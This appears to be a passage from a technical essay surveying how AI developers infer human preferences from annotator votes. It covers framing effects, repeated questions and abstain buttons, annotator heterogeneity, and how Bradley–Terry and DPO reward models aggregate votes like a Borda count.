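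Looking at how the brain reaches a decision could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if he held the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She decides to stay in. She might want the money and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but if we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, we could tell which she wanted.

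This assumes that we know what the parts of her thinking represent. In a computer program, a variable called "probability of winning" might hold that probability, but brains have no such labels. Armstrong's essay gives a simpler example in which knowing the whole mechanism is not enough. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. The mechanism is consistent with the switch overriding what the machine wants, releasing it from a constraint, or changing what it wants.

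A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* objects that pleasure and suffering may be physically different, even though the mathematics treats a reward function and its negative alike. If scientists could tell the two apart in the brain, that could show which sign the reward function should have. We would still have to assume that people generally prefer pleasure to suffering, but few would dispute this, and it would rule out the explanation that uses the negated reward function.

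### Borrowing people's assumptions about one another

Armstrong regards the problem as impossible in theory but manageable in practice. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions not derived from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

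*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* considers a company that wants to remove clickbait. Programmers label some examples, train a neural network to recognise more, correct its mistakes and repeat, as they might to recognise photographs of dogs. But clickbait is roughly something that people are likely to click on and wouldn't ultimately want to see, so every label includes a judgement about what other people want. According to the essay, programmers can legitimately use their own judgement because people's assumptions are so similar. It warns that the results may be poor in unfamiliar cases, and that programmers should look out for users whose assumptions differ from their own.

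Critics argue that learning these shared assumptions by observing people is no easier than identifying their preferences, because people's reasoning about what others want can also go wrong. Suppose Ann concludes that Ben prefers A, but would conclude that he prefers B if she thought about it longer. A system that copied her first conclusion would copy her mistake, and to correct it the system would need a theory of Ann's errors. Armstrong concedes that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences, but he thinks both can be extracted if we define preferences by how people's own mental models rate things as better or worse.

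That definition is a normative assumption, so the critics seem right that observation alone can't supply the answer. But a developer can observe which preferences people attribute to one another. If almost everyone agrees that an annotator who chose A because of a false claim made a mistake, the developer can measure that agreement. Using it as the standard of error is a choice, and probably a good one in easy cases. It helps less when people disagree, for example about whether preferring a comforting answer is a mistake.

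### What framing experiments can identify

Economists often try to infer preferences from choices that depend on arbitrary details, such as which option is the default. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on choices that a person makes consistently. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) identifies two difficulties with this proposal. Researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell who is consistent. The proposal also provides no information about the preferences of inconsistent people.

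Goldin and Reck call the arbitrary detail a frame. For a pair of answers, the frame could be the order in which they appear. Suppose 75% of annotators choose answer A when it comes first, but only 40% do when it comes second. If six in seven annotators saw A first, A would get 70% of the votes. If the developer had shown each order equally often, A would have got 57.5%, even though nobody's preference had changed.

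To interpret these votes, Goldin and Reck assume that the order does not affect what people want, and that each person sees a random order. Their main normative assumption is that anyone who would choose the same answer in both orders prefers that answer. Finally, they assume that the order affects everyone's choices in the same direction, so nobody would choose A only when it came second.

The 40% who choose A when it comes second would then also choose it when it came first, and the 25% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. The remaining 35% choose whichever option comes first, so we know nothing about what they prefer. The share of annotators who prefer A is 40% if none of this group does and 75% if all of them do, so the identified set runs from 40% to 75%. Finding this range doesn't require any annotator to see the same pair twice.

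The result depends on how much we assume:

| Assumption about the order | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| It may pull different people in opposite directions | 15 to 100% |
| It pulls everyone in the same direction | 40 to 75% |
| It pulls everyone in the same direction, and those it affects have the same preferences as the rest | 61.5% |

The results in the first row are possible even if some annotators are contrarians, who choose whichever answer comes second. Up to 25% of annotators could be contrarians, in which case only 15% would choose A in both orders and nobody would choose B in both. Contrarians can also make a majority misleading. If 60% of annotators chose A when it came first and 55% chose it when it came second, A would win in both orders, but as few as 15% might prefer it.

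The last row applies the 40 to 25 split among consistent annotators to everyone. Goldin and Reck warn that this is often wrong. They studied a pension plan in which some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. They found that most consistent employees, those who would make the same choice under either default, preferred to enrol. But the employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension, so treating the consistent ones as typical would have understated how many wanted it.

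A better approach is to change how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure. Suppose that with more time, 70% of annotators choose A when it comes first and 55% do when it comes second. Only 15% now follow the order, and the possible share who prefer A narrows to between 55% and 70%, so we can conclude that most annotators prefer A. If the extra time made nobody less consistent, we can also infer the preferences of the 20% who stopped following the order. Of every 20 such annotators, 15 now choose A in both orders and 5 choose B, so three quarters of them prefer A.

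The method can't detect an error that people make whichever answer comes first, such as believing a false claim in answer A. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach recovers preferences only when any mistakes come from a frame the researcher has varied.

A developer could also vary whether annotators see a correction to the false claim, but the correction may not be a frame. Goldin and Reck note that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not inconsistent, because the season changes what the person wants. Most people would agree that the order of two answers shouldn't matter. They would probably disagree about whether a warm tone should, and a developer can't settle that disagreement from the votes.

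Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, show that data can contradict some theories of framing. They study labels such as "bestseller" and assume that a label can only make a product more attractive. In their example, 70% of people choose product *a* when no product has a label, 45% do when only *b* or only *c* has one, and 10% do when both have one. Their theory rules out this pattern, even though it looks plausible. Labelling *b* alone makes 25% of people switch away from *a*, and so does labelling *c* alone. Labelling both can sway only people who would have switched for one of the labels, which is at most 50%, so at least 20% should still choose *a*. Even data that passed this test would not show whether people are better off choosing with the labels or without them.

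### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system records what the person watches but not how much they enjoy it. If the system assumed the person was choosing optimally from the start, it would treat the early experiments as preferences.

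What the system can infer depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The system can then do nearly as well as the person by recommending the person's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's.

But the system can't learn the whole reward function this way. Someone who watches only thrillers might enjoy nothing else, or might enjoy every kind of film equally. Both are consistent with zero regret, so no method can reliably tell them apart. If thrillers became unavailable, the system would have no basis for choosing what to recommend.

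Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for people who keep choosing every option some of the time. They assume that the person's reward estimates converge to the true rewards, and that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*β* × estimated reward), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable scale.) The system can then recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant, by counting how often the person chooses each option. Early mistakes matter less as choices accumulate.

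The system needs the value of *β*, and the person's errors have to fade. In this model, people learn because they experience the true reward after each choice. A viewer finds out whether they enjoyed a film, but an annotator who believes a false claim may never discover the mistake.

### Quick choices and considered ones

People may also repeat the same mistakes because they often choose without thinking. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who deliberates with probability *α* and then always chooses the best option. Otherwise, the person chooses intuitively, picking each option with probability proportional to its weight. The weights may reflect how familiar or noticeable the options are, and can conflict with the ranking the person uses when deliberating.

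In this model, a 70% vote for A over B doesn't reveal which answer is better, even if we know that people deliberate 20% of the time. If A is better, deliberation contributes 20 percentage points and intuition the other 50. If B is better, all 70 points come from intuition, so seven out of eight intuitive votes must favour A.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from every pair and every set of three options identify the ranking, the weights (up to a common scale) and *α*. If all choices were intuitive, adding a third option, C, would leave the odds between A and B unchanged, but deliberation changes them. If C is worse than both, only intuitive choosers pick it, so the odds shift towards the better of A and B.

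Suppose we add such an answer and 22% choose it. The odds of A against B then rise from 2.3 to 2.6 if A is better, and fall to 1.9 if B is better. We wouldn't know in advance that C was the worst, but we can recover the whole ranking by comparing the odds for all three pairs with and without the third answer.

In one of Masatlioglu and Vu's examples with four options, the model identifies *x* as the best option even though it looks like the worst from the observed choices. People choose *x* only 40% of the time against any other option, and less often than either alternative in the observed sets of three. They deliberate a fifth of the time and always choose *x* when they do, but their intuition usually favours the others. The model also predicts that *x* will be the most popular choice when all four are available, with 28% against 24% for each of the others.

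Data can contradict this model, because Masatlioglu and Vu give five conditions that the choice probabilities must satisfy. But even a perfect fit would not show that the considered ranking is the intended preference. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula could describe someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability *α* and otherwise uses their own judgement. In that case, the ranking belongs to the recommender, and the weights may be closer to what the person wants. The choices would be the same in both cases, so the developer would still have to decide whether to treat the ranking or the weights as the preference.

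## What a forced choice hides: error, disagreement and absent preferences

Most of the models so far assume that every annotator prefers one of the two answers, even when the recorded label is wrong. But some annotators may have no preference. If the interface has only two buttons, they have to pick an answer anyway, and the recorded vote doesn't show that they had no preference.

Suppose again that 70% of annotators choose A. Here are three populations that would produce this vote:

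- **Wavering.** Every annotator leans towards A but chooses it only 70% of the time, perhaps because the answers are close or because people are careless.
- **Divided.** 70% of annotators always prefer A, and 30% always prefer B.
- **Undecided.** 40% of annotators always prefer A, nobody prefers B, and 60% have no view and toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers choose A, which adds 30 percentage points to the 40.

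The same vote can come from a population in which everyone prefers A, 70% do, or only 40% do. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which populations fit a given vote, without assuming a choice formula such as Bradley–Terry. In their model, each annotator has some chance of preferring A, of preferring B, and of having no preference. An annotator's lean is the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B, so it is 1 for someone who always prefers A, −1 for someone who always prefers B, and 0 for someone who never has a preference. Three quantities describe the population. The average direction, *μ*, is the mean of the leans. Lasting disagreement, *τ*, is their variance. The absent share, *α*, is the average chance of having no preference.

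If people without a preference toss a fair coin, the share of votes for A is (1 + *μ*)/2, so a 70% vote means that *μ* is 0.4. Unlimited votes would therefore reveal the average direction exactly. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that the other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

*α* ≤ 1 − |*μ*| and *τ* ≤ 1 − *α* − *μ*².

The 70% vote allows an absent share *α* of up to 0.6 and lasting disagreement *τ* of up to 0.84 − *α*. The wavering population has *τ* = 0 and *α* = 0, the divided one has *τ* = 0.84 and *α* = 0, and the undecided one has *τ* = 0.24 and *α* = 0.6.

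Both limits hold because someone who has no preference a fraction *a* of the time can lean by at most 1 − *a* in either direction. Averaging this over all annotators gives the limit on *α*. A lean is never larger than 1, so its square is no larger than its size, and the average squared lean is at most 1 − *α*. Subtracting *μ*² from that average gives the variance, and so the limit on *τ*. To show that every combination within the limits is possible, Saravanan and colleagues mix a population in which everyone is alike with one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

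### Asking the same person twice

In all three populations, two different annotators will disagree about A and B 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The populations differ in how often people disagree with themselves. If the developer asks each annotator twice, those in the wavering population will change their answer 42% of the time, and those in the divided population never will. In the undecided population, the coin-tossers will change their answer half the time, so the overall rate will be 30%.

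Saravanan and colleagues prove that

*τ* = 2 × (disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves).

If we record a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, this is the covariance of one person's two answers. The formula works because the two answers share nothing except the person's lean. So if one person's two answers match more often than two strangers' answers do, people must lean in different directions or by different amounts.

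Asking annotators the same question twice can also reveal the noise rate *e*, which a single round of votes could not. Suppose everyone has a firm preference and slips with probability *e* each time, independently. Each annotator will change their answer with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 18% of annotators change their answer and most labels are right, *e* is 10%, and the 70% vote for A means 75% of annotators prefer A. This calculation requires only one comparison and no clean labels or anchor points.

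It does require everyone to have a preference. Suppose instead that nobody makes errors, 52% of annotators prefer A, 12% prefer B, and the other 36% have no preference and toss a coin each time they are asked. A would again get 70% of the votes, and 18% of annotators would change their answer when asked a second time. So the same votes and repeat answers could mean that 75% of annotators prefer A or that only 52% do.

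### Adding an abstain button

The developer can tell these two cases apart by letting annotators abstain. If people abstain exactly when they have no preference, the share who abstain is *α*, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is *μ*. But an abstain button can't replace repeated questions, because the wavering and divided populations would both still split 70–30, with no abstentions:

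| Population | Vote for A when forced to choose | Change their answer when asked twice | A, B and abstain, when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 70% | 42% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| Divided | 70% | 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| Undecided | 70% | 30% | 40%, 0%, 60% |
| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, all slip 10% of the time | 70% | 18% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 52% prefer A, 12% prefer B, 36% have no view | 70% | 18% | 52%, 12%, 36% |

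Any two rows differ in at least one of the last two columns, but neither column alone distinguishes all the rows. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, the two tests together identify all three quantities, but neither test does so alone. The developer could also combine the tests by offering the abstain button both times. This would show whether the same people abstain each time, and so whether 60% of annotators never have a view or everyone lacks one 60% of the time.

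Annotators may not use the button as the model assumes. Some people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, according to survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues review. Others may have a slight preference but abstain to save effort. A single button also groups together people who think the answers are equally good, people who can't compare them, and people who would rather not say. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would identify the size of each group, if people use them as intended.

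### How many labels it takes

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data would be enough to sort comparisons by whether *τ* and *α* are above or below chosen thresholds. Suppose there are *Q* comparisons, every true value is at least a distance *d* from its threshold, and the developer accepts a probability *δ* of getting any comparison wrong. With *L* = ln(6*Q*/*δ*), the following numbers are enough for each comparison:

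| Type of label | Number that is enough | One comparison, *d* = 0.1, *δ* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | 128*L*/*d*² | about 61,000 |
| Pairs of answers from the same person | 32*L*/*d*² | about 15,000 |
| Labels with an abstain option | 2*L*/*d*² | about 960 |

Estimating the share of absent preferences takes far fewer labels than estimating lasting disagreement. The developer can count abstentions directly, but has to calculate lasting disagreement from two separate estimates, each with its own error.

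These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and much less data may be enough. In a simulation with 360 comparisons, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per comparison and at most 64 labels of each other type. A rule that used both tests sorted the comparisons reliably, while rules that used only one test confused some categories. The formula would have required about 20,000 repeated pairs per comparison, but that figure is for the stricter goal of sorting all 360 correctly at once. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with real people.

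If we asked 100 people our single comparison twice, we could estimate the share who change their answer, accurate to within about ten percentage points. That is plenty to distinguish the wavering population (42%) from the divided one (0%), but barely enough to distinguish the wavering population from the undecided one (30%).

Because the formula also holds for averages, a developer can estimate lasting disagreement across a whole dataset with only three answers per comparison, two from one annotator and one from another. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they disagreed 27.4% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of that disagreement was lasting. If the labelers would also have contradicted themselves 27.4% of the time, none of it was. If they would never have contradicted themselves, *τ* was about 0.55 on average.

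### Memory, habits and shared mistakes

The repeat test assumes that, given a person's lean, their second answer does not depend on their first. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose half of the annotators in the wavering population do this. Only 21% of annotators will then change their answer, and the formula will give *τ* = 0.42 when the true value is zero. If all of them do this, the wavering population will look exactly like the divided one.

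A developer could wait longer before asking again, or put many other comparisons in between. But after a few months some people will have changed their minds, and the method would count those changes as noise.

Habits can cause an even larger error. When people with no view have to click one of two buttons, they may not choose each equally often. Suppose 70% of annotators have no view and click the first answer, A, while the other 30% all prefer B. The vote is 70–30 for A, although everyone who has a preference prefers B. Asking twice in the same order wouldn't help, because nobody would change their answer. If we don't know how often people with no view choose A, then under the formulas of Saravanan and colleagues, *μ* could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7 for this vote, so we can't tell which answer people prefer on average.

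The developer can prevent this error by showing the answers in random order, so that position favours neither answer overall. Randomising would not help if people without a view chose the longer answer instead, because its length stays the same wherever it appears.

Neither test can detect a mistake that people make consistently. In the earlier example, the 30 annotators who chose A because of a false claim would give the same answer next week and see no reason to abstain. Both tests would indicate a divided population in which 70% firmly prefer A, although only 40% would on reflection. If the false claim fooled everyone, the developer would find no disagreement of any kind.

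Saravanan and colleagues note that *τ* measures stable differences between people, whatever their cause. Those differences may come from people's values or from how they read the instructions. The developer would want to preserve differences in values and remove differences in interpretation, but needs evidence beyond *τ* to tell them apart.

### Choosing among three answers

We may know that annotators' preferences differ without knowing how they differ. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask whether we can infer from choices what types of annotator there are and how common each type is. In their model, an annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and the weights differ from person to person. Each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry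 formula, applied to their own rewards, and the developer sees one choice per annotator.

Choices between two answers provably can't identify the annotator types. Suppose half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half chooses A with probability *s*, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − *s*, so every comparison splits 50–50. The votes would look the same if both groups felt twice as strongly, or if everyone clicked at random.

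The ambiguity also affects lopsided votes. Suppose answers differ only in length, and 70% of people strongly prefer longer answers while 30% strongly prefer shorter ones. Votes between any two answers of clearly different length will split about 70–30. They would split the same way if 40% of people strongly preferred longer answers and the other 60% clicked at random. Comparing more pairs of answers would not help to distinguish the divided population from the undecided one.

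Now suppose each annotator picks a favourite from a long, a medium and a short answer. If people are divided, about 70% will vote for the long answer, 30% for the short one and almost none for the medium one. If 60% click at random and the rest prefer the long answer, the votes will be 60% for the long answer and 20% for each of the others. We can tell the two cases apart by the medium answer's share of the vote, because people with strong tastes in either direction avoid that answer, while random clickers choose it a third of the time.

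Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and others. Under this theorem, one choice per person from at least three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of types. The theorem also assumes that the features of the answers vary enough, that the answers people see don't depend on their type, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

Chidambaram and colleagues call their feedback "ternary" because annotators choose among three answers, but people with no view still have to pick one. An abstain button also gives annotators a third option, but it lets them decline to choose. Without one, the method can identify people with no view only by assuming a formula for how everyone chooses. If the reward were not a weighted sum of the chosen features, or choices did not follow the logistic curve, the method could mistake one kind of population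 for another. Saravanan and colleagues need no such formula, but they have to contact the same person twice and rely on that person to use the abstain button correctly.

A developer who wants to keep using pairs could instead collect many varied comparisons from each annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can reveal a person's weights, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so a realistic reward model would require very many. The developer also has to record which answers came from the same person. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even the average reward across people is impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons.

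Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third answer by simulating annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice among phrases describing a personality. Their method sorts annotators into groups and trains a model for each. When annotators chose between two phrases, the best models predicted the preferences of the opposite personalities 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, little better than chance. When they chose among three, both figures rose to 58.4%. For the remaining personality, two phrases did slightly better than three (65.1% against 63.4%).

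Models trained with known personalities and more data reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the two opposites. So a third option helps in a case designed to make pairs fail, but most of the difficulty of learning the types remains.

### Do people answer without a preference?

Absent preferences would matter little if they were rare. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two sets of human feedback on AI.

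In the PRISM dataset, people rated chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores, and they treat gaps of that size as more than ordinary noise. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

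They judged that 25 of the 44 cases (57%) showed no underlying preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, the person had probably formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings, so it doesn't measure how common absent preferences are. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people could reasonably care about. They had little choice but to rely on judgement, because repeated ratings alone can't separate people with no view from people with an unstable one. Saravanan and colleagues prove this for votes. An abstain option would have provided some of the missing evidence.

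The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of similar prompts and found gaps of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases. That count overstates the inconsistency, since more than half of the cases involved prompts that differed in how harmful they were. Among prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of the gaps were larger than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

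Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise.

But random noise could produce the same pattern on a scale with a maximum. If careful annotators rate a prompt at 80, someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 and so appear more permissive. In that case, removing inconsistent annotators would improve the verdicts. Alternatively, people who rate almost everything near 100 may look consistent because they make few distinctions, while people who use the whole scale have more room to vary. Removing the people who use the whole scale would then discard real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve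 a reward model. Their study also used ratings, and people may be more consistent when comparing two answers side by side.

### Choices that people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested side-by-side comparisons using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive face from two photographs, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

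Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After choosing the better answer in a pair, participants sometimes had to explain their choice on a new page. This page showed only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, it showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps (95% interval 86 to 94%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

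One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate" information.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the choices were meaningless. People had made their choice before the swap, and the experiment did not test whether they would make it again. Their explanations suggest that many had some reason for it:

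| What the explanation matched | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer shown after the swap | 21% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 35.5% |
| The person reported the swap | 9% |

Some people may also have noticed swaps without objecting, since nine participants who had reported none described the manipulation when asked afterwards. Showing only one answer made swaps harder to notice than they would be on a platform that keeps both in view. AI models classified the explanations, though Wu checked by hand the classification of what each one matched. The study had 50 participants, so the rate for professional annotators is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

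The result also matters for the repeat test, because if people barely remember which answer they chose a moment ago, memory may be less of a problem than it first seems. But a third of the explanations still matched the original choice, so people had not forgotten everything. Earlier experiments that Wu cites also found that people misled about which face they had chosen tended to carry the false preference into later choices. A first answer can therefore influence the second even when the person misremembers it.

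Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from random choices, but people with firm, opposing preferences could also produce such a rate. Since each person saw each pair only once and could not abstain, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from random choices and how much from opposing preferences.

A reward model's accuracy may not reveal a large number of absent preferences either. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed random labels in the HH-RLHF training data. Reversing 30% of the labels, which on average has the same effect as replacing 60% with coin tosses, lowered a small reward model's accuracy on the untouched test labels by only 4.5 percentage points. The average reward gap between the better and worse answers was much more sensitive, and reversing about 16% of the labels was enough to halve it.

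## Combining the preferences of many people

Suppose a developer has removed every slip from the feedback, and 70 of 100 annotators still choose A. The group's preference depends on what we take the votes to represent.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as reports about a question with one right answer. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In 1988, the economist Peyton Young built on this idea by looking for the ranking that makes the recorded votes most probable. On this reading, the 30 votes for B are mistakes, and nothing is lost by overruling them.

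The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi instead treated preferences as expressions of different interests. On this view, the 30 people who chose B lose something if A wins, and there is no right answer for the group until we say how to weigh their loss. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of these reasonable conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and doesn't let one person always decide. In 1955, Harsanyi showed that if people and the group both follow the standard axioms for choosing under risk, and the group respects unanimity, the group must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

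Comparisons alone don't show which reading applies. Suppose 70% of votes favour A over B, 70% favour B over C, and 70% favour A over C. Here are three explanations:

| True rankings, best answer first | Labels flipped | Share who put A last |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: A, B, C | 30% | 0% |
| 70%: A, B, C; 30%: C, B, A | none | 30% |
| 40%: A, B, C; 30%: B, A, C; 30%: C, A, B | none | 0% |

The first row is Condorcet's case, and the other two involve real disagreement. More votes on these pairs would never distinguish the three rows. Asking the same people twice could distinguish the first row from the others, as we saw in the previous section, but if a disagreement persists, some people might still be making the same mistake both times.

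Repeated votes also couldn't separate the second row from the third, although 70% of people put A first in one and only 40% in the other. These rows use a construction from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). If one person ranks the answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, we can replace them with one who ranks them A, B, C and one who ranks them C, B, A without changing any pairwise share. A developer would have to ask for favourites or whole rankings to tell the two populations apart.

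Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't included in the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they were following and any momentary error. The same mathematics covers all of these. For example, Thurstone's bell-curve model can describe either one person whose judgement varies from moment to moment or a population whose tastes vary from person to person.

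### The voting rule inside a reward model

If votes express different interests, the target is undefined until someone chooses an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the training loss acts as such a rule when developers fit a single reward model to everyone's votes, even if they don't think of themselves as choosing one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss combines people's preferences by Borda count. In a Borda count election, each voter gives no points to their last choice, one point to the next, and so on. Ranking the candidates by total points is equivalent to ranking them by their average share of the vote against each of the others.

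The proof starts from what must be true when training has finished. If raising or lowering A's reward slightly would no longer improve the fit, then the model's predicted shares for A against every other answer must add up to the recorded ones:

sum of predicted shares for A = sum of recorded shares for A.

The same holds for B. If A has a higher reward than B, the model predicts a higher share for A than for B against every opponent, so A's sum is larger. (We count each answer as getting half the votes against itself, so both sums cover the same opponents.) So the rewards rank the answers by their average recorded share.

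This assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real training departs from these assumptions, because developers have few comparisons and the reward model must generalise across prompts.

Restricting the reward model can make the result worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Ge and others that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward can rank one answer above another even though every voter prefers the second. A true Borda count never does this, since each voter gives more points to the answer they prefer.

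Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when annotators follow different instructions. They trained a reward model on a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer for half the labels and the less harmful answer for the other half. The data given to the model did not show which instruction each label followed. They then tested the model on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into producing something harmful. It scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels.

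To reduce this, they trained a model to estimate a range of rewards for each answer and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. In one version, this lowered the failure rate from 32% to 13% without reducing the model's accuracy on helpfulness. Judging by the bottom of the range is also an aggregation rule, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. But the method assumes that the hidden context varies independently between the two answers, and no one can confirm that from the votes alone.

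### How other answers change the result

Under the Borda count, the relative ranking of two answers depends on which other answers annotators see. Suppose 70% of annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and 30% rank them B, C, D, A. Nobody makes errors, and the developer collects comparisons of every available pair equally often.

| Answers compared | A's average share | B's average share | Higher reward |
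|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 30% | A |
| A, B and C | 70% | 65% | A |
| A, B, C and D | 70% | 77% | B |

Adding C and D gives B a higher reward than A, although nobody thinks C or D is the best answer and 70% of annotators still prefer A to B. The fitted model would predict that most annotators choose B over A.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that DPO has the same problem, and that changing how often each answer appears can be enough to cause it. In one example, two equally large groups of people assign rewards to three answers. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second's are 3, 9 and 4. DPO favours the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but favours the first answer when the third makes up 4%. Unlimited data would not help, because the developer would only learn more precisely how the answers compare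 with the ones in the sample.

The paper looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated how much different political groups valued each response, then simulated comparisons between responses. Changing how often each response appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top response for 136. Because this test used multiple-choice survey responses and simulated comparisons, the 20% is not an estimate of how often chatbot training has this problem. However, the effect clearly doesn't require unusual preferences.

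### How much people care

Votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by one unit of reward, and 40% prefer B by ten. B's average reward is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 units. But if nobody makes errors, A still gets 60% of the votes, just as it would if everyone cared equally.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from error-free comparisons, because two populations can vote identically and have opposite averages. In the 70% vote for A, for example, A has the higher average reward if both sides care equally, but B does if the 30% care three times as much as the 70%. The averages are equal when the minority cares about 2.3 (7/3) times as much. A developer who assumes that the minority cares at most twice as much could therefore conclude that A is better on average.

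Errors can make votes more informative about this. Return to the 60–40 population, but suppose each person now chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own rewards. People who prefer A by one unit choose it only 73% of the time, while people who prefer B by ten almost never choose A. A's share of the vote is

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 44%,

so B wins. The people who care less make more errors, which moves the vote towards the side that cares more.

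This effect has a limit, because people who prefer B by ten units already choose it nearly every time. If the other 60% preferred A by three units instead of one, A would get 57% of the votes, although B's average reward would still be 2.2 units higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one answer and the other 10% find it offensive. The offensive answer gets 56% of the votes despite its lower average reward.

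The developer also has to know how errors relate to how strongly people feel. If the 40% who prefer B by ten units were also ten times as uncertain as everyone else, they would choose A 27% of the time, and A would win with 55% of the choices.

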